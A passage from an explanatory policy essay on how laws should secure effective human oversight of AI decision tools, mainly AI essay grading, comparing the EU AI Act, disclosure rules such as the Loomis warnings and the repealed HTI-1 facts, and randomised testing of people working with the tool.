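Suppliers and users of systems already on the market by December 2027 need to comply only if the design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, those responsible for it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A system counts as already on the market once the supplier has sold the first unit of that type and model, so a supplier that sells a grading tool to one school in November 2027 can go on selling the same version afterwards. A state school could therefore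 use that version outside these rules until August 2030, and a private school might be able to do so indefinitely.

This arrangement could discourage suppliers from improving their displays. The lawmakers did not specify whether a new results screen counts as a significant change of design, so a supplier who fears that it does has a reason to keep a bad screen.

Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers did postpone the rules that classify them, so a pupil who invoked the right today would probably face the objection that those rules do not yet apply. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July amendment weakened this duty, which previously required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff's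 AI literacy was sufficient.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until late July. The final version was due by the end of the year, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a law firm's overview. The final guidelines will settle how the Commission interprets the education categories, though only a court's interpretation is binding.

### Must anyone prove that oversight works?

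Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but requires only that the supplier enable people to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether lawmakers should have regulated the bias itself. Under the present wording, a supplier could put "AI can make mistakes, check every mark" at the top of the screen and argue that it has met the requirement, even though experiments have found that instructions do not prevent the bias.

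*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) makes the same criticism with a medical example. In a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments from scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper presents this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates and "cannot prevent". The result suggests that having a qualified person in charge is not enough. But the bias's share of errors could be large even if errors were rare, and we can't tell from this figure whether a display designed to meet Article 14 would have helped.

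Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although automation bias depends on the setting as well as the design. For example, a school could give a teacher 120 essays to mark by Monday, using a display that the provider tested with teachers who had all afternoon. Article 26 requires the school to provide "necessary support", which might include time, but it doesn't specify how much.

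Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which compares the Act with EU data-protection law, argues that this demands more than a person's presence in the process. Article 9 also obliges suppliers to test these systems, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, for compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The Act therefore requires some evidence about oversight, but it does not specify what to measure. A supplier could measure how often teachers correct a wrong mark, or only whether the override button works.

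A technical standard could close that gap. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has since 1985 set essential requirements and left the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. A product that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be held accountable.

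A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards at the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). An earlier plan, which the Serbian standards body ISS still lists, put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, but human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, released the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (the English version is DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). The standard will create a presumption of conformity only after the committee finishes it and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

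The draft has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", separate from the one on awareness, so it evidently does not treat awareness as enough. But the contents list published by DIN shows both clauses and the start of the next topic on a single page, which leaves little room for a test method, let alone thresholds for uses as different as marking essays and screening visa applications. By contrast, remote biometric identification gets about three pages, including a clause on keeping reviewers independent.

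The test would be hard for any committee to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that auditors can check documents or accuracy against fixed thresholds, but cannot easily check effective oversight this way. An auditor can quickly check whether a teacher is able to change an AI's mark, but to learn whether teachers change the right marks, she has to give them essays with AI marks she knows are wrong and see what they do. She then needs to know how many missed errors are too many, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

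*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers an alternative, a checklist that turns Article 14 into questions for employers and suppliers. It asks, for example, whether the interface offers several outputs instead of one or reveals information in stages, and whether more than one person oversees each case. Using the same questions would lead a supplier of the grading tool to consider choices that the Act leaves open, but the supplier could answer yes to all of them without learning whether teachers catch more wrong marks.

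Suppliers can meet Article 14 only in part through design. They can build an override, an explanation and a screen that asks for the teacher's mark before showing the AI's, but they cannot control the teacher's workload or whether the head of department discourages overrides. A standard could require suppliers to show that the design works under stated conditions, and schools could then be required to maintain those conditions.

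Even then, the supplier of a grading tool would certify its own compliance, because the only Annex III systems in the amending law's list of categories for outside assessors are biometric ones. National authorities can investigate later, but by then the tool may already have helped to mark a year's exams.

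## The case for disclosure

It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a supplier has published a grading tool's error rate than whether teachers oversee the tool effectively. Supporters of disclosure rules want the law to require suppliers to publish facts like the error rate, and to let the people who design and use the screen decide how it presents the tool's outputs.

Supporters of disclosure have other reasons besides easy enforcement. A teacher who knows that a tool marks second-language writers too low can allow for this when marking pupils whose work she has read all year. A design standard that hid every AI mark until the marker had entered her own would treat an examiner with twenty years' experience the same as a new recruit. Disclosure is also cheap for a supplier that has tested its tool, since it mainly has to write down the results. A supplier that has done no tests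 would have to spend more, but buyers would also want to know that the tool was untested. An error rate also stays useful when new technology replaces the dashboard.

People who never see the screen can also use published facts. Researchers, journalists and rival suppliers can check a supplier's test results, and a school can compare them with its own experience.

### Three audiences

The decision-maker, the institution that buys the tool and the pupil or parent affected need different facts at different times.

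A teacher with a pile of essays has a few seconds to consider each AI mark. She needs information relevant to that particular essay, for example that it is twice as long as any the supplier used to test the tool. A school authority choosing between products has weeks and can ask a statistician to read a forty-page test report. It needs figures that allow a fair comparison and a description of the pupils in the supplier's tests. A parent usually takes an interest only after a bad result. She wants to know whether AI was used in marking her child's work, who made the decision and how to challenge it.

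A single document would serve these people badly, because the teacher will not open a forty-page report and a one-line warning gives the school authority almost no information. The main existing rules differ in which of the three they are meant to inform.

### Written warnings for judges

The best-known rule requiring disclosure to a decision-maker comes from a criminal case in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge who sentenced him to six years had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS displays the scores as three bars, each on a scale from one to ten.

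Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices rejected his appeal but required any presentence report containing the scores to carry written warnings. In paraphrase, a judge must learn that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
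- the scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
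- the developer intended the program for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing

The court combined warnings with limits on how judges may use the scores. According to the passages reproduced in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. She may still consider the scores when deciding whether to divert someone from prison, whether he can be supervised safely in the community, and on what terms, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

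This approach respects the judge's authority and leaves the three bars as they were. But none of the warnings includes an error rate. A judge who reads that the program may overrate the risk of minority offenders does not learn by how much. She could ignore the score, lower it by a point or use it unchanged, and each response would be consistent with the warning. The first warning in the list is a notice that information is missing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and received few answers. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they had thought about the warnings.

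The court had no evidence that its warnings would change how judges use the scores, a question that researchers have since tested by experiment.

### Facts about medical tools, and their repeal

HTI-1, a US health rule, required much more detail. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary but hard to avoid. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

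From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, had to make 31 facts about it available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical blog, gives examples:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data from which it learned
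- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

ONC expected hospitals to choose better tools once they could see such facts. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years. The estimate was plausible, given the poor record of Epic's sepsis alarm.

By the end of 2025 the office had changed its position. In a proposal in the Federal Register (2025), it wrote that it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified any of these facts. It had also found no evidence that the requirement had led hospitals to test or drop a bad algorithm. Software developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. They also complained that the rule applied to them but not to the many other technology companies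 selling similar tools.

ONC adopted the proposal. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the government's audit office, confirms that the final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends developers' duties to keep the facts up to date and to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The programme's basic usability requirements remain, so the regulator gave up disclosure but kept some control over design.

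The repeal is weaker evidence against disclosure than it first appears. The facts had been available for less than a year when ONC proposed removing them, and there may be no public evidence that anybody read them only because nobody published a count. The claim about busy clinicians came from companies that had to pay for compliance. That cost is unclear, because the $1.55 billion the government expects to save covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

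According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some said the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. This is plausible, since a committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alarm has more use for validation data than a doctor on a night shift. But ONC's statement covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. Neither side has shown how often anybody used the information.

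Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, as the essay recommends. A large hospital group may well succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. Many of the tools don't go through FDA review, so only the federal nondiscrimination rule governs them.

### Test reports for parents

US schools have worked under an older disclosure rule for more than twenty years. States that take certain federal education funds must test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grades 3 to 8 and at least once between grades 9 and 12, and in science less often. The U.S. Code requires a report of each pupil's results that helps parents, teachers and school leaders understand and address the pupil's academic needs. The report must arrive as soon as practicable, "in an understandable and uniform format" and, as far as practicable, in a language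 the parents can understand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assessment reports* also requires the report to compare the pupil's achievement with the state's standards.

The same part of the law serves the other two audiences. Schools and districts must receive an analysis of results by test item, so that they can see, for instance, that many pupils failed the questions on fractions. States must publish evidence that their tests are technically sound, including on their education department's website, where researchers can read it, though parents are unlikely to.

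The words "understandable and uniform" go beyond pure disclosure because they concern how the facts are presented as well as their content, though the provision does not prescribe a layout, colours or a type of chart. Uniformity helps a parent compare this year's report with last year's, or one child's with another's. "Understandable" is harder to enforce because the provision sets no test of whether parents understand a report.

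The rule covers state tests, so it does not apply to a dropout score or a teacher's mark on an essay graded with an AI tool's help. But if a state used AI to score the essays in its annual reading test, the duties to report results clearly and publish evidence of quality would still apply, because they cover the test regardless of who or what marks it.

### A model card for an AI grader

A model card is a short structured summary of an AI tool's data, uses and limits. The facts that HTI-1 required amounted to a model card. Schools have no equivalent rule, but work on automated marking gives a good idea of what a card for a grading tool should contain.

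*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. When another AI model grades the answers, the standard calls for the grading model's name, any modifications to it, a description or examples of its instructions, and its level of agreement with human graders, if measured. These details matter in education too. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between AI and human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. An agreement figure from one university therefore may not hold at another, or at the same university after the supplier rewrites the prompt.

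Agreement is also only one consideration. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) names two requirements that researchers have long emphasised. *Reliability* means consistent scoring, and *validity* means that the scoring measures what it is supposed to measure. A tool that gives the same essay a 12 every time is reliable, but if it awards the 12 for the essay's length, the mark is not valid.

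Here is how a card might look for the history grader described earlier, which proposes a mark out of 20 with a pass mark of 10. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Name of the underlying model; supplier's prompt last changed in March |
| Use | Proposes marks for typed final-year history essays; a teacher sets the mark |
| Unsuitable uses | Other subjects, handwritten work, detecting cheating |
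| Test | 2,000 essays from 12 schools, which teachers marked without seeing the tool's marks |
| Agreement | Same pass-or-fail result as the teachers on 94% of essays |
| Proposed fails | Teachers passed 60 of the 300 essays that the tool would fail |
| Consistency | On a second run, the mark moved by two or more points for 3% of essays |
| Groups | Marks for second-language writers averaged 0.8 below the teachers' marks; no gap for other pupils |
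| Known weakness | Rewards length |
| Funding | The supplier paid for the test |
| Updates | Supplier repeats the test after any change of model or prompt |

The entries on agreement and proposed fails describe the same test. The tool and the teachers both passed 1,640 of the 2,000 essays and both failed 240, so they agreed on 94%. But the teachers disagreed with one in five of the tool's proposed fails, and a teacher reviewing a proposed fail needs that figure. If a disclosure rule required only "accuracy", the supplier could comply by publishing just the 94%.

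A disclosure rule therefore has to specify which figures the supplier must publish, and for which groups. Choosing these figures takes some expertise, and it weakens the claim that such rules don't regulate presentation at all. But a legislature can require suppliers to publish how often a system wrongly gives a fail without deciding where that number goes on the screen.

### What a notice to parents should contain

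Many notices state only that an organisation "may use AI". That is true of almost any school, so a parent cannot learn from it whether a tool assessed her child or whether it influenced the mark. The EU's duty to inform pupils at least requires a definite statement.

A useful notice for the same grading tool might read:

> An AI tool read Maya's history essay and proposed 8 out of 20. Her teacher read the essay and gave it 9, which is below the pass mark of 10. The tool sometimes marks too low, especially for pupils writing in a second language. You can write to the school office by 12 June to ask for the tool's comments, and for a second teacher to mark the essay without seeing either mark. The new mark will replace the old one if it is higher.

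The notice names the decision, separates the tool's part from the teacher's, mentions a weakness that might apply to this child, and offers a remedy with a deadline. The remedy matters most, because a parent who learns that an AI tool misjudged her daughter is no better off if she has nobody to complain to.

The school can write this notice only if it has kept the tool's mark as well as the final one. It also has to be willing to pay for second markings, which could become expensive if many parents ask. A school could limit the cost by sending the full notice only when a pupil fails, or when the tool's mark and the final mark correspond to different grades.

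Clear notices may also help schools. *Machine-Assisted Grading* cites research linking transparency and consistency to pupils' willingness to trust AI marks. But trust is not a good measure of a notice, because an honest notice about a poor tool should reduce trust.

### If nobody reads it

Critics object that people do not read the disclosures the law requires from suppliers, or read them and carry on as before. Time is a large part of the problem. If a teacher has 120 essays and spends thirty seconds reading a warning beside each mark, the warnings alone take an hour, so she will soon stop looking. The supplier may even benefit, because if she approves a high mark for a long, empty essay, it can blame her by pointing to the card, which states that the tool rewards length.

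Disclosure can also change a judgement in ways that nobody intended. If teachers defer to the label "AI", as in the grading experiment that Brookings mentions, a law requiring "AI-generated" beside every proposed mark might make some marks worse, even though the label is true. The label is part of how the mark is presented, so supporters of disclosure cannot treat it as neutral information. They could require the school to tell teachers about the tool in training, and to record the source of each mark in the log and the parent's notice, without requiring a label beside the mark. Whether that would be better depends on how teachers respond to unlabelled marks, which they may trust too much for other reasons.

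The defenders' best reply is that disclosure also serves audit and appeal, which work even if the original decision-maker ignores the disclosure. If a teacher never opens the marking tool's model card, an appeal panel can still read it, see that the tool marks second-language writers too low, and order the work re-marked. An auditor can compare the tool's proposed marks with the final ones across a district.

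For example, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, has a pilot scheme called WISeR that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, while the approval rate after human clinical review was 84%. So for every 100 requests, the AI withheld approval from 38, and reviewers then approved at least 22 of those. The public knows this because the agency kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain them. The figures show how much the scheme depends on its human reviewers, regardless of what those reviewers had been told about the AI.

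Journalists also contributed to the *Loomis* warnings. According to *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), published by ProPublica, the court cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The investigation had compared the scores of people arrested in a Florida county with their later criminal records, which did not require knowing the secret formula.

Audit and appeal usually come after the harm, and an appeal helps only those who make one. A pupil who has already lost a university place may gain little from a corrected mark in October. A single school may also have too few cases to notice a pattern, such as bias against second-language writers. At the rates on the invented card, a school that marks 100 essays a year would see about 15 proposed fails, of which teachers working alone would have passed three. A state authority that collected the records of 200 schools like this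 would have about 600 of these essays to examine.

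## The case for testing the person and the tool together

A regulator could ask the supplier of a grading tool only for evidence that teachers who use it give fewer wrong marks than teachers who mark alone. Under this performance standard, the regulator would not review the screen or the model card, and the supplier could redesign the screen every month as long as the results held up.

Testing the person and the tool together avoids the problem the FDA had when it used a list of options as a proxy for independent thought. It also accounts for things that affect the result but that no display rule covers, such as the number of essays a teacher has to mark by Monday.

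A simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, suggests how much that freedom could help. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) estimates how many jurisdictions would meet an error target if AI flagged suspect payments for staff to correct. When staff relied on the flags alone, 21 jurisdictions met the target if staff corrected every real error flagged. When staff also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 met it even if staff corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged. A rule on how flags should look could at best have raised the correction rate, while an agency with an error target could have chosen to add the ordinary reviews.

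### Green's argument against untested oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

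An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having somebody click "approve". Discretion helps only if people override the right outputs. Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. London police, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defined "meaningful" input.

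Green also objects that a human overseer makes a bad tool look safe and then takes the blame for it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. Because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

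He also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The Wisconsin justices upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS scores. But the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if they are not allowed to change any, there is no reason to show them to judges. A court could find out whether the changes are improvements only by comparing sentences with and without the scores.

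Green would therefore make the agency prove its case before it adopts a tool:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm should have any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police.
2. It tests whether people can oversee the tool, first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. It goes ahead only if the tests suggest that the tool improves decisions.
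3. It plans how to monitor use afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
4. The public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The default assumption is that oversight does not work. Green found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before adoption. The AI Act has since gone some way towards this, but it does not specify what suppliers should measure. Green also leaves much of that open, mentioning accuracy and fairness as common standards and saying that the meaning of "improves" depends on the decision.

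### A trial with judges

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out a way to measure whether AI improves decisions. They compare the decisions of a person alone, an AI system alone, and a person who can see the AI's recommendation. They applied the method to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return to court or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple tool that scores the person's risk from age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the PSA results in a randomly selected set of cases. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

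A judge can err by releasing someone who is then arrested for a new offence, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The researchers combine the two errors into one expected loss:

R = share of cases wrongly released + ℓ × share of cases wrongly given cash bail

ℓ is the weight given to an unnecessary bail order relative to a release that leads to a new arrest. When ℓ = 1, the two errors count equally and R is the share of wrong decisions.

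Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it, so a trial cannot measure the loss for either the judge alone or the judge with the tool. It can measure the difference between the two losses if people are assigned to the groups at random. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 500 harmless people without the tool and 520 with it. We don't know how many harmless people each group contained, but because the groups were formed at random, the number should be about the same in both. The judge with the tool must therefore have set unnecessary bail for about 20 fewer people.

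The tool never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison. The missing information is mainly from cases where the judge required cash bail and the tool would have recommended release. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' case counts, these were 89 of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation.

The recommendations affected the judge's decisions, which differed from them in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in 24% when the judge had. But they did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The tool's decisions alone would have been harsher than the judge's and required more unnecessary cash bail. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts.

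How the tool and the judge compare overall depends on ℓ, the weight given to an unnecessary bail order relative to a release followed by a new arrest. The judge alone was clearly better than the tool alone when ℓ was at least 1.78. At lower weights there was no clear difference, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any weight tried, from 0.01 to 100. A regulator who sets a performance standard has to choose such a weight, and Ben-Michael and colleagues make that choice explicit.

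These interim results cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in one county, and the researchers offer them as an illustration. The results fit only part of Green's argument. His rule would have barred the county from adopting the tool, because the trial did not show an improvement. But letting the tool decide would have led to more unnecessary bail, so the judge's involvement was useful.

### Adding the display

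The Dane County trial varied whether the judge saw a recommendation, not how it looked. The method also works with more than two groups, so a tester could assign displays at random in the same way. Write H for the person, A for the AI system and d for the display. The tester then compares R(H+A, d), the expected loss when the person uses the tool with that display, with R(H) and R(A):

- If R(H+A, d) is lower than R(H), the tool with this display is better than no tool.
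- If R(H+A, d) is lower than R(A), the person improves on the tool.

Many systems would fail one of these comparisons. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A regulator that required systems to pass both comparisons might reject most of those on the market. Where the law already requires a person to decide, beating R(H) is the more sensible minimum. If R(A) is the lowest of the three, a school can no longer claim that keeping a teacher in charge reduces errors, though it may still want her there, perhaps because pupils can ask her to explain her decisions.

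In an invented example, a tool marks 1,000 essays and gets 100 wrong. Teachers review all the marks using one of two displays. They correct some of the wrong marks but also make some correct marks wrong.

| | Wrong marks fixed | Good marks spoiled | Wrong marks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Display 1 | 60 | 30 | 100 − 60 + 30 = 70 |
| Display 2 | 80 | 70 | 100 − 80 + 70 = 90 |

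A supplier that counted only the errors caught would choose display 2, which leaves 20 more pupils with a wrong mark than display 1. Suppose also that teachers marking the same essays without the tool would get 80 wrong. Teachers using display 1 would then give fewer wrong marks than either the tool or the teachers alone, but teachers using display 2 would give more than they did without the tool.

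The ranking could change if the two kinds of error did unequal harm. Display 1 leaves 40 of the tool's errors and adds 30 new ones, while display 2 leaves 20 and adds 70. Display 2 is better if a spoiled mark does less than half as much harm as an uncorrected one. That assumption is hard to defend in marking, since a wrong mark hurts the pupil whoever caused it. It is easier to defend for a sepsis alarm whose errors are mainly missed cases, where an uncorrected error leaves a patient untreated and a spoiled output may lead only to a needless blood test.

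Counting only the errors caught can mislead, because people can always catch more errors by objecting more often. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model reviewers who suddenly lose their automated checker. Reviewers who wrongly object to 5% of good work detect 21.5% of the errors, while equally skilled reviewers who wrongly object to 20% detect 50.6%. Published tests can omit these wrong objections. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught the most errors may not be the most useful reviewer.

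### How many reviews a test needs

Testers usually want a design with 80% power at a 5% significance level. That means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a one-in-twenty chance of announcing a difference when none exists. To compare correction rates p₁ and p₂ under two displays, the number of wrong outputs needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

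The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving the gap makes the test about four times as large. If one output in ten is wrong, testers who rely on ordinary work need an average of ten reviews to get one wrong output.

| Correction rates compared | Wrong outputs per group | Ordinary reviews per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | about 150 | about 1,500 |
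| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 | about 14,700 |

At ten minutes an essay, 14,700 reviews take 2,450 hours in each group. A usability test with 15 people per group, like the FDA's, is too small to answer a question like this one. More accurate tools require even larger tests because errors are rarer. If only one output in fifty were wrong, each group would need 73,500 reviews. To detect the same five-point gap among second-language writers, who wrote a tenth of the essays, a regulator would need 147,000 reviews per group instead of the original 14,700.

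Testers can reduce the number of reviews they need by planting errors. They take essays whose correct mark a panel has agreed, and alter the tool's mark on some of them. If half the marks are wrong, reviewers see 1,470 wrong outputs in 2,940 reviews, compared with 14,700 reviews if one mark in ten is wrong. If the essays are old, the planted errors put no pupil at risk.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planting defects can make people seem better at detecting them than they normally are, and cites research on visual search in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A teacher who finds a mistake in every second essay stays more alert than she would be in an ordinary week. The planted errors may also be of the wrong kind. Every AI system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were omissions, where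 Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed that weakness. It would be safer to copy errors the tool has made, and to plant them in perhaps one output in ten or twenty for at least part of the test.

The test also needs enough correct outputs to measure how often teachers wrongly change them. In the invented example, teachers wrongly change 30 of 900 correct marks with display 1 and 70 of 900 with display 2. By the same formula, detecting a gap of that size would take about 410 correct outputs per group.

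Districts can also reach these numbers by pooling their reviews. Ten districts that use the same product could each contribute 1,470 ordinary reviews per display. But 30 essays marked by one strict teacher give less information than 30 marked by 30 different teachers, so *Counting the Bandages* advises analysing results by worker. Even if differences between teachers accounted for only 5% of the variation, a test with 30 wrong outputs per teacher would need about two and a half times as many wrong outputs as the table gives. Having every teacher use both displays, on different essays, avoids much of this increase.

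A test that is too small usually finds no significant difference. That result blocks the tool if the supplier has to prove a benefit, as Green proposes, but allows it if a critic has to prove harm, which gives the supplier a reason to keep the test small. The regulator would therefore have to set both the target and the number of reviews in advance.

### Results that go out of date

A tool that passes its test can still change the people who use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it. The closest evidence Gan and Gan found comes from colonoscopy. Before hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was observational, so less effort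 by doctors or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall.

If teachers lose skill in the same way, R(H) rises over the years, and the tool more easily outperforms teachers working alone because it has made them worse. A regulator can prevent this by keeping the teachers' results from before adoption as the benchmark and periodically testing them with and without the tool. Periodic testing has a precedent in nuclear power, where licensed reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year.

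Suppliers also change their models and screens far more often than once a year. A full trial of each version would not be feasible, but a fixed set of old essays with planted errors could serve as a quick check, provided the supplier never sees the essays.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

In the tests described so far, the tester knew which outputs were wrong. Even in bail cases, identifying wrong outputs requires some simplification. In *Triage Score*, a follow-up that uses 9,855 cases from a trial in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) object that a risk score predicts only what happens if the judge does not intervene. Some defendants would commit a new offence with or without cash bail, some only without it, and some only because of it. The correct decision depends on what would happen under each choice and on how much one values each result.

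Dropout tools have the same problem. A flag on a pupil who later leaves school is accurate, but it does her no good if tutoring could not have kept her there. Testers can compare outcomes for whole groups of pupils instead of judging each flag. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested little or no effect. Such comparisons measure the outcome that matters most to a school, but they take years, and advising or tutoring may account for more of the result than the screen does.

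Green's test is hardest to run on the decisions for which he most strictly requires it, which are those that need a lot of discretion. He would leave these mainly or wholly to people, and would allow even a trustworthy algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. In university admissions, for example, no later event shows who should have been admitted. Grades exist only for the applicants who got in, and most universities also want things that grades don't measure.

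One substitute is a panel of experienced people who rate each decision without knowing which display produced it. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), 31 educators rated 38 teaching plans by an AI tutor in two rounds several weeks apart, with an average of 6.5 ratings per case. They did not know that the researchers had replaced some of the plans between rounds. Such ratings are worth little if the raters disagree widely, so their agreement also needs checking. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) did this for a hospital experiment by having ten annotators rate the same 50 errors. Agreement doesn't prove that a panel is right, however. Admissions officers trained in the same office, for example, may share the same prejudices.

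A tester can also plant factual errors, which are not open to argument the way a judgment about whether an applicant deserves a place is. For example, the tester can omit advanced mathematics from the tool's summary when the course appears on the applicant's transcript, then count how many officers notice.

A third method is to show comparable officers the same files with only the display changed. If officers who see an applicant's score in green admit her and those who see it in amber reject her, and this happens more often than disagreement between officers who see the same display, the colour is affecting decisions. The comparison measures the size of the effect but not which colour leads to better decisions. It is also safer than rewarding consistency alone, since officers who all copy the tool are perfectly consistent. A standard for admissions might therefore require officers to catch,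 say, nine in ten planted factual errors and allow a change of display to alter no more than two decisions in a hundred, while leaving officers to judge each applicant's merits.

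## Two cases against display rules: trust professionals, or restrict the tool

Disclosure rules, design standards and performance standards all assume that a public authority should have some say in how a teacher and an AI tool work together, and that the tool should be used in the decision at all. Some critics reject the first assumption and would leave the display to the people who sell and use the tool. Others reject the second and would bar certain tools from decisions about pupils, however their outputs are displayed.

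### Leaving the display to suppliers and users

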